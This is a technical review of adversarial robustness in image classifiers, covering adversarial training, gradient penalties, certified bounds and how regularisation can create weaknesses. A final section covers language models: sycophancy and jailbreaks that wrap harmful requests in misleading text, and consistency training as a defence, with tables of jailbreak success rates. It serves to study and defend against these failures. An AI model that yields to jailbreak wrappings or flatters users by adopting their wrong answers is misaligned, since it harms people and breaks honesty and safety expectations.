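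According to *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rises with the size of the network and the data set but levels off near 90%, partly because some of the attacked images also fool people. Under this threat model, a change of 8/255 can alter the apparent right answer for those images, which violates adversarial training's assumption that the right answer stays the same.

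On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, the usual radius is 4/255. *VanillaBench*, which compares all 186 robust networks in four RobustBench rankings with ordinary networks, reports 78.8% clean accuracy and 62.1% robust accuracy for the top entry, which also builds on adversarial training. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports similar accuracies, 79.7% and 62.3%, for a large adversarially trained network tested on 1,000 images.

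The robust networks in *VanillaBench* are still less accurate on clean images than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. For CIFAR-10 networks robust to L2 attacks of length 0.5, a weaker threat, the average loss in clean accuracy was 3.5 points.

### A challenger without adversarial examples

The strongest alternative to adversarial training in 2026 changes the network's design. Habibi and colleagues built a network whose units behave like coupled oscillators, each pulled towards agreement with its neighbours. If an attack disturbs a few units, the others can pull them back. The team first trained the network to predict one altered view of an image from another, then trained it to classify, using no adversarial examples at either stage.

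The oscillator model reached 76.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, above the best RobustBench entry. Its oscillators start in random states, so the same image can produce different scores each time. Habibi's group therefore tested it with a version of AutoAttack that averages gradients over 20 random starts. This differs from the test behind the RobustBench figure, and the group does not treat the two results as directly comparable.

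An earlier RobustBench entry shows why the choice of attack matters for networks like this. It added a dynamical system, designed to settle back after a disturbance, to an adversarially trained network. It scored 71.3% under the standard attacks but 64.2% when the evaluators also used attacks made against the original network. To check for this kind of overestimate, Habibi's group ran attacks transferred from another network and attacks that need no gradients.

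The result does not support weight decay or any other explicit penalty. An ordinary network trained on the same prediction task had almost no robustness, while the oscillators alone gave 65.0%. Robustness dropped sharply when each oscillator had four dimensions instead of two, even though clean accuracy rose.

### Attacks that training did not cover

An L∞ radius of 8/255 allows every colour value in a CIFAR-10 image to change by up to 0.031. Changing all 3,072 values by that much gives a total change with an L2 length of about 1.74. An L2 attack limited to a length of 0.5 is smaller overall, but it can put the whole change into one value. That value then changes by 16 times the L∞ limit, which never happens in L∞ training.

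*Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten RobustBench networks, with scores from 43.2% to 70.7%, against L∞, L2 and L1 attacks. It argues that testing with several norms exposes failures that testing with only one misses.

Reznik's group looked for failures without using a distance limit. They took two adversarially trained ImageNet networks and two classes, such as a lion and a golden retriever. An evolutionary search adjusted the input to an image generator until one network confidently classified the image as the first class and the other classified it as the second. They made 1,008 images using pairs drawn from four networks. Sixty people then chose between the two classes for each image they saw.

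Each network agreed with people's choices 49% to 51% of the time on images made to set it against another network. The two networks always give opposite answers, so exactly one of them matches each person. The four figures therefore have to average about 50% whatever people choose, and that average is not evidence of guessing.

A fairer test used 17 other robust networks that had not been used to make the images. Their classifications matched people's 67.3% of the time, while people matched each other 81.3% of the time. So the robust networks classify these images partly as people do, but still make errors that people mostly avoid.

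Reznik and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, that used images on which an adversarially trained network and an ordinary one disagreed. People tended to agree with the adversarially trained network.

### Penalising sensitivity across the whole image

A penalty on a network's input gradient is closer to adversarial training than weight decay is. For a small L∞ change, the loss is nearly a straight line, and the worst change raises it by about ε times the L1 norm of its gradient:

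$$\max_{\|\Delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\Delta,\,y) \;\approx\; L(\theta,x,y) + \varepsilon\,\big\|\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big\|_1$$

This is the dual-norm identity again, with the gradient in place of a linear model's weights. It holds only approximately because the gradient changes with the image. An explicit regulariser can penalise the last term without anyone having to create an attacked image or mark which pixels matter.

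Early results for explicit regularisation were somewhat worse than those for adversarial training. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) reports that adversarial training was about five points more robust than the best penalised networks but took more than twice as long.

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, then made the method work well on ImageNet. They used a Swin Transformer, a modern image network, and minimised

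$$0.8\,L(\theta,x,y) \;+\; 1.2\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\,\big\|\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big\|_1$$

with ε = 4/255. The value σ = 0.225 adjusts for the scaling of the pixels before they enter the network. The penalty uses only unaltered images. For comparison, the researchers trained the same network on PGD examples made in three steps. Both runs started from a network already trained on ordinary images.

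| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust at 1/255 | Robust at 2/255 | Robust at 4/255 | Time per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.75 s |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% | 1.85 s |
| Adversarial training | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% | 2.94 s |

The penalty achieved 92% of adversarial training's robustness at 4/255 in 63% of the training time, but it also reduced clean accuracy. This suggests that the reduction comes mainly from making the network less sensitive, rather than from a difficulty specific to training on attacks.

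The gap between the two defences widens from 0.4 points at 1/255 to 4.5 at 4/255. This would be expected if the penalty does not capture the curvature of the loss, which matters more for larger changes. The adversarially trained network was also trained at exactly 4/255, so training it at a smaller radius might have widened the gap at that radius. A stronger penalty raised robust accuracy to 52.5% but lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points.

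The gradient penalty saves time because it needs fewer passes through the network. Ordinary training makes one pass forwards to compute the loss and one backwards to find how to change the weights. Each PGD step adds another two, so training with three steps takes eight passes and training with seven, as Mądry's group did on CIFAR-10, takes 16. The gradient penalty takes five, because it also requires computing how changing the weights would change the input gradient.

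When people marked the irrelevant pixels, a gradient penalty could miss steep slopes between the training images. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested their network for this weakness using PGD at radii up to 32/255, eight times the training radius. Its accuracy fell gradually and stayed within ten percentage points of the adversarially trained network's. The AutoAttack results in the table include an attack that does not follow the gradient, so a flat slope at the image alone could not have produced those results.

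The method needs smooth units. A ReLU unit's slope jumps when the unit switches on or off, which makes it hard to predict during training how a change in the weights will affect the penalty. The researchers replaced the ReLU units in a ResNet-50, an older network, with GeLU units, whose slope changes gradually. They trained both versions with each defence and measured robustness at 4/255.

| Defence and type of unit | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
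|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty, ReLU | 16.9% | 6.8% |
| Gradient penalty, GeLU | 60.3% | 30.0% |
| Adversarial training, ReLU | 59.5% | 31.6% |
| Adversarial training, GeLU | 59.3% | 32.6% |

Changing the unit raised robust accuracy by 23 points with the gradient penalty but by only one point with adversarial training. Earlier studies may therefore have rejected gradient penalties partly because they tested them on networks with unsuitable units. The penalty also needed an adaptive optimiser such as Adam and a very low learning rate at the start, when the gradients are largest.

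The same experiments suggest which directions are irrelevant in a photograph. An ordinary network was much more sensitive in the flat parts of an image than along the edges of objects. Both defences reversed this. Rodríguez-Muñoz's group then trained a network to align its gradients with the edges, without limiting their size. It reached 35.0% robust accuracy and 76.8% accuracy on clean images. Controlling where the network was sensitive thus gave over 60% of adversarial training's robustness, although other penalties that concentrate a network's sensitivity can make it less robust.

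### Networks with a guaranteed limit

Accuracy under attack shows only that the attacks tried so far have failed. An explicit limit on the network can rule out every attack of a given size. The usual tool is the Lipschitz constant, the most that a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. If K is such a limit for the difference between any two class scores, then

$$\text{no change shorter than}\quad \frac{m(x)}{K}\quad\text{can alter the answer for } x$$

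where m(x) is the gap between the highest score and the next highest. For a linear model with two classes and an L2 attacker, K is the L2 norm of the weights, and this is the exact distance to the decision boundary.

Galloway's group point out that a small Lipschitz constant K is not enough by itself. Halving all the scores halves K, but it also halves the gaps between them, so the guaranteed distance is unchanged. One solution is a network in which no layer can increase the distance between two inputs. This fixes K, so training can enlarge the guaranteed distance only by widening the gaps between scores.

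For a network of ReLU layers, multiplying the largest factors by which each layer's weights can stretch an input gives a valid K for the network's output. Weight decay controls this product only loosely. A layer that passes 64 signals through unchanged, with 64 weights of 1 and all the others at 0, has a stretch factor of 1, but the L2 norm of its weights is 8. For four such layers, multiplying the L2 norms gives a limit of 4,096, when the true limit is 1. A defender who wants a guarantee should therefore limit the stretch factors directly, rather than the sum of the squared weights.

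Such a limit applies in every direction and at every possible input, so the defender doesn't need to know which directions are irrelevant. But the limit also restricts the network's response to the object. A guarantee against L2 attacks also covers L∞ attacks poorly. To cover every L∞ change of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the guarantee would have to extend to an L2 distance of 1.74, more than three times the radius in RobustBench's L2 ranking.

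The main CIFAR-10 ranking includes one network, from 2020, with a proven guarantee against L∞ changes of 8/255. The guarantee relies on bounds calculated through the layers, like the interval bounds used with masks, instead of a single Lipschitz constant. It covers 32.2% of test images, and the network classified 32.6% correctly under attack, so the bounds are almost as tight as they could be. The network's clean accuracy is only 44.7%, which is lower than the best adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack, though that network has no guarantee.

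### Weight decay inside adversarial training

Adversarial training and weight decay are often used together. Rodríguez-Muñoz's group, for instance, included weight decay in the recipe they used for both defences. One reason to combine them is that a network can overfit to the attacked versions of its training images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through training and then falls, while it keeps rising on the training images. Stopping near the peak worked about as well as any other single remedy they tried, including L1 and L2 penalties.

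The strength of the decay may have been part of the problem. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani (2023), in *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay*, reset λ at each training step in proportion to

$$\frac{\|\nabla_\theta L\|_2}{\|\theta\|_2}$$

This method adjusts λ during training to keep the weight decay gradient at a roughly constant fraction of the loss gradient. As the network fits its training examples and the loss gradient shrinks, the decay weakens too, much like the penalty inside adversarial training's loss in a linear model. Compared with the best fixed λ, the method improved robust accuracy by a relative 10% or so on CIFAR-10 and about 20% on CIFAR-100, a similar data set with 100 classes.

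Adversarial training can fail more suddenly when it uses one-step attacks to save time. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, trained a small network on CIFAR-10 using FGSM with a random starting point, at ε = 16/255. By the end, it classified 76.6% of FGSM examples correctly but none of those from a ten-step PGD attack. The same collapse happened in all three runs.

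Their explanation is that FGSM's changes come to contain a faint pattern specific to the image's true class, and the network learns to use that pattern instead of becoming robust to the attack. Similarly, when the two-weight model trained on stored attacks, the useless input began to predict the label. Here the attacks are recomputed at each training step, but using a single gradient step limits the possible changes so much that the network can still learn to recognise them. Training with several PGD steps did not cause this collapse in their comparison.

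After the collapse, a few weights in each layer were far larger than the rest. Zhao and colleagues found that an L2 penalty, which penalises large weights more heavily, did not stop the network from losing its robustness late in training. Capping weights at a fixed limit helped only partly, and the collapse could return.

They then designed a penalty that leaves most weights almost alone. For a weight w in a layer whose average absolute weight is a, it is approximately

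$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{|w-a|}{a}-10\Big)\,|w-a|$$

A weight of 2a costs almost nothing, while a weight of 21a costs about 3.6 billion times as much. Under an L2 penalty, the second weight would cost only 110 times as much as the first, so a price high enough to remove it would also press on the weights that the network needs. With the new penalty, all three runs were stable. Final accuracy was 74.8% on clean images, 22.7% under a 50-step PGD attack and 15.7% under AutoAttack. (The radius was twice the usual one, so these figures are not comparable with RobustBench's.)

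For deep image classifiers, adversarial training is the better-supported defence against a known L∞ attacker, because its objective directly measures the damage an attack does and it has the best results on the standard tests. Weight decay is harder to justify, since the size of the weights is a poor indicator of what an attacker can do, and it has mostly helped when added to adversarial training. Penalising the input gradient is the strongest explicit alternative to adversarial training. This penalty follows from the same threat model and takes less compute to train, but it needs smooth activation functions and does worse relative to adversarial training as the attacker's radius grows.

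## Penalties that concentrate a network's sensitivity

Deep networks often contain neurons they seem not to need. Engineers remove these neurons to save memory and computing time, and some add a training penalty that makes removal easier. In *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025) found that these penalties can make a network easier to attack because, although an attacker cannot exploit the removed parts, those that remain become more sensitive.

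Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, W. The singular values of W are the factors by which it stretches inputs along perpendicular directions. Nuclear-norm regularisation penalises the sum of the singular values and tends to leave a few large ones. Group lasso penalises the length of each row of W, which holds the incoming weights of one neuron, and tends to leave a few dominant neurons. A low-rank layer has a similar effect by design, because its W has at most a fixed number of nonzero singular values.

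### Structure and scale

Compare two layers with two inputs and two outputs each:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}5&0\\0&5\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}7&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The squared weights add up to 50 in both layers, so weight decay penalises A and B equally. A stretches every input by 5, while B stretches some by 7 and others by 1. A random change of length 0.1 grows to about 0.5 in either layer (as a root-mean-square average). But an attacker can make a change of the same length in the first input alone, which B stretches by 7, and it grows to 0.7. Concentrating the weights therefore helps an attacker without making the layer more sensitive to random noise.

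The gap widens with the size of the layer. In a layer with 400 singular values and a fixed sum of squared weights, the largest singular value is 20 times as big when it is the only nonzero one as when all 400 are equal.

Barsbey and colleagues separate the two influences in a bound. Let σ₁ be the largest of h singular values, and let the k largest make up a share ρ of the total. If the k-th largest is (1 − β) times σ₁, then

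$$\sigma_1 \;\le\; \underbrace{\frac{\rho}{1-\beta}\cdot\frac{\sqrt h}{k}}_{\text{structure}}\;\cdot\;\underbrace{\|W\|_F}_{\text{scale}}$$

where the last factor is the square root of the sum of squared weights. The proof takes two steps. The k largest values add up to at least k(1 − β)σ₁, and all h together add up to at most √h times the scale. With k = 1, the bound gives 5 for A, which is exact, and 8.75 for B, whose true value is 7.

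This bound covers L2 attacks. For L∞ attacks, the bound depends on the largest sum of absolute weights in any row, which is again 5 for A and 7 for B. The L∞ bound rises when a few rows dominate, but falls when each row has only a few large weights.

In a deep network, the damage also depends on whether the layers stretch the same direction most. Two copies of B in a row stretch the first input by 49, compared with 25 for two copies of A. But if the second layer has the 1 and 7 swapped, the pair stretches both inputs by only 7. Barsbey's group therefore includes a correction for alignment between layers in its bound. In a small network trained to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, the full bound correlated at 0.947 with the rise in loss under attack, although it was about ten times the actual rise.

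### What happened to trained networks

In their first experiment, Barsbey and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 400 units on MNIST. They applied a nuclear-norm penalty and rescaled the first layer's weights after every step to keep their overall size constant. As the penalty grew, the singular values became more concentrated and accuracy under attack fell sharply. The attacks also lined up more closely with the dominant directions and changed the hidden layer's output more.

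A comparison of two CIFAR-10 networks found the same pattern in attacks on individual images. Across 100 images, attacks on the network without the penalty used all of the 20 strongest directions, while attacks on the penalised network relied on a few. PGD settled on one of these few within six steps, and an attack using only the network's output scores found it in about 200.

The pattern held in larger networks on CIFAR-10, including a fully connected network with four hidden layers and a convolutional ResNet-18. Both became less robust as group lasso or low-rank layers concentrated their weights. The researchers also used a group lasso to fine-tune a pretrained vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches, and a pretrained Swin Transformer, which they trained on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. The attacks had an L∞ radius of 2/255.

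| Strength of group lasso | ViT on CIFAR-10, clean | ViT, robust | Swin on SVHN, clean | Swin, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.0% | 38.3% | 88.9% | 38.4% |
| 0.005 | 92.1% | 36.9% | 88.7% | 35.7% |
| 0.01 | 89.3% | 21.9% | 88.0% | 32.6% |
| 0.05 | 87.3% | 12.3% | 88.1% | 15.5% |
| 0.1 | 82.9% | 11.1% | 87.5% | 8.3% |

The Swin results are the more worrying, because clean accuracy hardly moved while robust accuracy fell by 30 points. However, the radius is only a quarter of the usual one for CIFAR-10. Barsbey's group chose it because networks without adversarial training fail almost completely at 8/255, which would hide any difference between them.

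The researchers also fine-tuned CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, on captioned photographs with a penalty that favours a few dominant neurons. This was enough to make it do worse under attack on ImageNet, which was not part of the fine-tuning. In another test, they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, froze it and added a new final layer for CIFAR-10, and the weakness carried over to the new task.

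Adversarial training raised robust accuracy overall, but networks trained against PGD at the standard radius still lost about the same proportion of their robustness when the penalty increased. The penalty had one practical advantage in adversarially trained networks: when the researchers deleted whole filters, the penalised network kept its accuracy better than the unpenalised one. However, it did not match the unpenalised network with all its filters in place at any level of deletion.

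A few dominant directions also make it easier to find a universal perturbation, a single change that fools a network on many images. Barsbey and colleagues tested this by varying the group lasso and the scale of the weights separately. Larger weights without a group lasso made the network more vulnerable only to ordinary attacks. A stronger group lasso, with the scale held constant, made it more vulnerable to universal perturbations as well. When they trained networks on universal perturbations, the strongest filters became more equal in size.

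### The tug-of-war in group lasso

Holding the overall size of the weights constant isolates the effect of structure, but it also removes the main benefit of a penalty, which is smaller weights. An ordinary group lasso can change both structure and size. Its penalty is the sum of the row lengths, which is 10 for A and 8 for B. A network can therefore reduce its penalty from 10 to 8 by switching from A to B, which raises the largest singular value from 5 to 7, or by keeping the structure of A and shrinking both weights to 4, which lowers the largest singular value to 4.

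If the network can fit the data with smaller weights, it can shrink them all. If fitting the data requires strong responses, keeping a few strong neurons and dropping the rest lowers the penalty more than shrinking every weight.

In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, an ordinary group lasso slightly improved robustness at first, then reduced it as the penalty grew. Barsbey's group attribute the early gain to smaller weights and the later loss to concentration. Smaller weights may not fully explain the early gain, because a version of the penalty that ignores scale also produced a slight one in ResNet-18, though not in VGG16, an older convolutional network.

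### Weight decay and overlapping features

Weight decay penalises A and B equally in a single layer, but across two layers it can favour concentration. Suppose two linear layers together stretch a signal by a factor g. The sum of their squared weights is smallest when each layer has a weight of √g, which gives a sum of 2g. The minimum penalty for producing the same overall effect as A with two layers is therefore 2 × (5 + 5) = 20, compared with 2 × (7 + 1) = 16 for B. Across two layers, weight decay thus acts like a nuclear-norm penalty.

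*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) studies how this affects a network's features. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, which is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, meaning that a change in one feature also changes the network's representation of others.

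Consider three inputs, each giving the evidence for one class, where the right answer is the class with the most evidence. The network has to squeeze the three inputs into two dimensions, and gives them the directions

$$v_1=(1,0),\qquad v_2=(0,1),\qquad v_3=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,-1)$$

If the network also computes the score for class i along vᵢ, the best L2 attack for moving an input from class 1 to class 2 changes input i in proportion to vᵢ·(v₂ − v₁), which is −1, +1 and −1.41 for the three inputs. The attack changes the third input the most, even though that input is irrelevant to whether class 1 has more evidence than class 2. With a third dimension, v₃ could be perpendicular to v₁ and v₂, and the attack would not change the third input.

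In trained networks of this kind, PGD found nearly the same attacks as this formula gives, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. Robust accuracy fell as the overlap grew, from 92.0% for five classes in five dimensions to 75.8% for four classes in two dimensions and 11.1% for eight classes in two dimensions. Having more classes also makes the task harder, but that cannot explain why four classes did worse than five.

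Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with increasing weight decay. They measured the effective dimension of the networks' internal representations as the number of principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance. They also measured how well the overlap between the classes' weight vectors predicted an attack's side effects on the scores of the other eight classes.

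| Weight decay λ | Effective dimension (out of 384) | Correlation between overlap and side effects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 0.14 |
| 0.3 | 12 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | 9 | 0.68 |
| 1.5 | 8 | 0.79 |
| 2.0 | 6 | 0.79 |

The biggest jump comes when the effective dimension drops from 10 to 9, the point at which ten class directions can no longer all be perpendicular. Stevinson's group conclude that ordinary regularisation may accidentally create adversarial weaknesses.

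That conclusion goes further than the results. The correlation shows that interference shaped the attacks more as weight decay increased, but not that the attacks succeeded more often. The paper gives no robust accuracy for these networks. The largest λ is also 20 times the value the group used in their other image experiments.

The closest evidence comes from networks with a deliberately narrow layer before the output. Narrowing that layer from ten dimensions to two lowered clean accuracy from 89.1% to 57.6%, but lowered robust accuracy at 2/255 only from 13.8% to 11.5%. The ten-dimensional network had little overlap between its classes and was still easy to fool, so most of its weakness must have had another cause. Stevinson and colleagues say only that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples, and that other causes may matter more in some networks.

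### Where sparsity helped

Other studies have found that removing weights makes networks more robust. Guo and colleagues repeatedly deleted the smallest third of a network's remaining weights and retrained it after each round. In small networks on MNIST and deeper ones on CIFAR-10, robustness to both L∞ and L2 attacks rose at first, then fell once too few weights were left. Linear classifiers became more robust only to L∞ attacks.

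They found the same rise and fall with an L1 penalty on the outputs of hidden neurons. This penalty leaves more neurons inactive on any given image. The table shows results for two MNIST networks, one fully connected and one convolutional.

| Network | Inactive neurons | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Average L2 change needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 45% | 98.2% | 28.6% | 1.32 |
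| Fully connected | 76% | 98.3% | 39.9% | 1.59 |
| Fully connected | 95% | 98.0% | 21.0% | 1.14 |
| Convolutional | 51% | 99.1% | 73.9% | 2.78 |
| Convolutional | 97.5% | 99.2% | 77.3% | 3.17 |
| Convolutional | 99.6% | 99.1% | 67.4% | 2.08 |

These results conflict less with Barsbey's than they seem. Guo's group deleted small individual weights, while Barsbey's penalties act on whole neurons or directions. Deleting scattered weights leaves each neuron with fewer inputs, which helps against an L∞ attacker because fewer weights with the same L2 norm have a smaller L1 norm.

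In experiments by Barsbey and colleagues, adding an L1 penalty on individual weights made up for the harm that group lasso did under L∞ attacks, but did not reduce the harm that the nuclear-norm penalty did under L2 attacks.

Guo's group also let the overall size of the weights change. They proved that deleting weights at random lowers an upper limit on a network's sensitivity, but the proof assumes the remaining weights stay the same. Retraining can enlarge them, which may partly explain why extreme deletion backfired. In one fully connected network with 98.2% of its weights removed, accuracy under FGSM rose from 26.6% to 38.2%, but the average L2 change needed to fool it fell from 1.39 to 1.11.

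Sparsity can also help with adversarial training, where networks tend to overfit to attacks on their training images. *Sparsity Winning Twice* (2022) reports that a suitable degree of sparsity narrows the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images, while keeping clean and robust accuracy competitive with dense networks.

### Small mixtures that weight decay leaves behind

Some of a network's weakness to attack may come from weights so small that they seem harmless. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) proved this in *Feature Purification* for a two-layer ReLU network on artificial data. Each input combines a few features, about k out of d possible ones, and every feature counts towards one class or the other.

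Ordinary training gives many hidden neurons one main feature each, which the task needs. It also gives each neuron a tiny amount of nearly every other feature, which Allen-Zhu and Li call a dense mixture. On a clean input, only a few parts of the mixture are active, and they largely cancel. An attacker can activate all the parts at once, in the direction that does the most harm.

Zhou and Pei (2025), in *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training*, restate the sizes involved. If m is the mixture in one neuron, x a clean input and Δ an attack aligned with the mixture, then, leaving out constants and logarithms,

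$$|m\cdot x| \lesssim \frac{k}{d}\,\|x\|_2, \qquad |m\cdot\Delta| \approx \frac{k}{\sqrt d}\,\|\Delta\|_2$$

With 10,000 possible features and 25 present at a time, the mixture responds to a clean input of length 1 with at most about 0.0025. It responds to an attack of the same length with about 0.25, or 100 times as much. The attack also affects many neurons together, so a much shorter attack is enough to flip the answer.

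Weight decay does not solve this problem. Allen-Zhu and Li included it in training, together with a second penalty that grows with the cube of the length of each neuron's weight vector. Robust accuracy stayed near zero, even with unlimited data and extremely long training. At each step, gradient descent moves the weights in the direction that correlates best with the label on average. Every feature correlates with the label, so training keeps adding a little of each feature to every neuron even as the penalty shrinks the weights.

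Adversarial training removes the mixtures because they raise the loss under attack. Allen-Zhu and Li started from an ordinarily trained network and continued training with a simple one-step attack. They proved that this brings robust accuracy close to 100% against every change of the allowed size. The main features barely change, and training mostly removes the mixtures. Experiments on CIFAR-10 partly supported this account. In one ResNet-34, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 0% to over 42%, while most neurons' weights kept nearly the same direction. Clean accuracy fell from over 80% to over 65%, a drop that the theorem does not predict.

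Zhou and Pei offer one reason for that drawback. In their model, each class has two features, and some images show only one of them. When a network starts to learn the second feature, that feature comes with its own mixture, which adversarial training has not yet cleaned up. This new weakness can raise the loss on attacked images by more than the feature lowers it, so the network may never learn to use it. In their worked example, learning the second feature would raise the average error under attack by about 0.15, although they chose the numbers by hand to illustrate the effect.

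### Unused directions and needed features

Much of the disagreement about penalties comes down to what they remove. Suppose layer A has a third input that never varies in training, with a leftover weight of 3:

$$\begin{pmatrix}5&0&3\\0&5&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The largest singular value is √34, or about 5.83, and setting the leftover weight to zero lowers it to 5. Deleting the weights on an input cannot raise a layer's largest singular value. The task doesn't need this weight, so no other weight has to grow to replace it. Weight decay is therefore a sound defence for unused dimensions. Barsbey and colleagues accept that compression may help when it removes directions that the data do not use.

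A penalty starts to do harm when it suppresses features that the task needs. The network must still produce strong responses, so it produces them with fewer neurons or directions, as in the change from A to B, or makes the features overlap. Moderate pruning may help because a large network has spare weights that can be removed before this happens.

Dense mixtures are harder to remove because they consist of useful features in neurons where they aren't needed. A penalty on weight size doesn't distinguish a useful feature in the right neuron from a trace of it in the wrong one, whereas adversarial training does, because only the trace helps the attacker more than it helps the task.

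When weight decay is used as a defence, a weak penalty over a long training run is safer than a strong one. Any positive λ eventually removes the weights on unused dimensions, but a larger λ compresses the needed features more. Clean accuracy is a poor guide to when this compression has gone too far. The Swin Transformer lost most of its robustness while its clean accuracy fell by 1.4 points, and Guo's convolutional network became easier to fool with no visible loss of clean accuracy. The defender therefore has to measure robust accuracy as the penalty increases, or at least monitor the largest singular value of each layer.

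## Language models and irrelevant text in a prompt

An irrelevant feature can be a piece of text in a language model's prompt. If a user asks a factual question and mentions that they think the answer is B, models often adopt that opinion even though it has no bearing on the facts, a failure known as sycophancy. An irrelevant sentence in an arithmetic problem, such as one about somebody else's apples, can make a model get the answer wrong. A jailbreak, which is special wording put around a harmful request, can make a model comply when it would otherwise refuse.

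A language model splits its prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them all through the same weights. Irrelevant text, such as the user's opinion, therefore has no weights of its own, unlike the black corner pixel, whose weight could be removed by weight decay without harming performance. Shrinking the weights that process the opinion would weaken the model's response to the question as well. An explicit penalty has to apply to the model's response to the irrelevant text, which means comparing what the model does with and without that text.

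### Two forms of consistency training

Consistency training pairs a clean prompt x, which contains only the question or request, with a wrapped prompt x′, which adds an irrelevant cue. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested two ways of making a model treat x′ like x.

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua and colleagues had introduced earlier, works on the model's answers. Before training begins, the model answers the clean prompt, and this answer, y₀, becomes the target for the wrapped prompt. Fine-tuning then minimises

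$$-\log p_\theta(y_0 \mid x')$$

where the probability is the one that the current model gives to that answer. BCT trains on altered inputs, but it isn't adversarial training in the full sense, because nobody regenerates the wrapped prompts as the model changes.

Activation consistency training (ACT) is an explicit penalty. As a model reads a prompt, each layer updates a list of numbers for every token, known as its activations. ACT records these for the clean prompt in the original model, with parameters θ₀, and charges for the squared distance from them on the wrapped prompt:

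$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(l,t)\in S}\big\|h_{l,t}(\theta,x') - h_{l,t}(\theta_0,x)\big\|_2^2$$

Here h denotes the activations after layer l at token t, and S covers every layer and every token in the longest ending that the two prompts share. S includes the whole question if the user's opinion comes before it, but may include only the markers that close the user's turn if a jailbreak adds text after the request. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) points out that in practice the shared ending is often only these markers.

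Irpan's group first tested whether matching activations would help. They ran Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, on prompts in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and overwrote its activations with those from the clean prompt. The model then avoided the suggested answer 86% of the time, compared with 49% before. Overwriting a single layer gave only 65%, so ACT applies its penalty to every layer.

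In a linear model, if the wrapping adds Δ to the input and the response to the clean input stays the same, such a penalty on the output is (w·Δ)², which is weight decay only along Δ. Suppose two irrelevant inputs have weights of 3 and 4, and all the wrappings in the training data change only the first input. Training drives the first weight to zero but leaves the second at 4, so an attacker can still use the second input. A penalty on the dual norm of the weights would have acted on both weights.

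### Sycophancy and ordinary ability

The sycophancy training pairs came from three question sets (ARC, OpenBookQA and BIG-Bench Hard), with a user who says they prefer a wrong answer. Irpan's group tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. The first three columns of figures show how often each model avoided the user's wrong suggestion, and the last three show its accuracy without any suggestion.

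| Model | Avoids suggestion, untrained | BCT | ACT | MMLU accuracy, untrained | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 61.6% | 58.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 76.9% | 78.7% | 77.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 65.9% | 66.0% | 66.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 81.4% | 82.3% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 90.3% | 89.1% | 87.8% |

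BCT and ACT both improved the Gemma models' results by 10 to 15 points. Gemini was already fairly resistant, and its gain from ACT is within the margin of error. Irpan's group write that ACT tended to have smaller side effects on MMLU, but the table doesn't support this. ACT lowered the MMLU scores of the smallest model and Gemini by about 2.5 points each, while BCT never lowered a score by more than 1.2.

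Using the model's own answers as targets matters, because fine-tuning Gemini on answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much weaker model, reduced its MMLU accuracy to 66.4%.

### Jailbreaks and refusals

For jailbreaks, Irpan's group wrapped harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, in several kinds of misleading text. They kept only the pairs where the model refused the clean request and complied with the wrapped one, which left 830 to 1,330 examples per model. The tests included jailbreaks not in the training data. They also included harmless requests that look harmful, because a model could resist every jailbreak by refusing every request.

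| Model and training | Jailbreaks that worked, ClearHarm | Jailbreaks that worked, WildguardTest | Harmless requests answered, XSTest | Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B, untrained | 71.3% | 44.4% | 74.4% | 93.3% |
| with BCT | 3.5% | 17.4% | 72.1% | 90.5% |
| with ACT | 13.5% | 24.6% | 75.6% | 95.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B, untrained | 76.4% | 55.5% | 93.0% | 97.1% |
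| with BCT | 11.0% | 18.4% | 93.0% | 89.4% |
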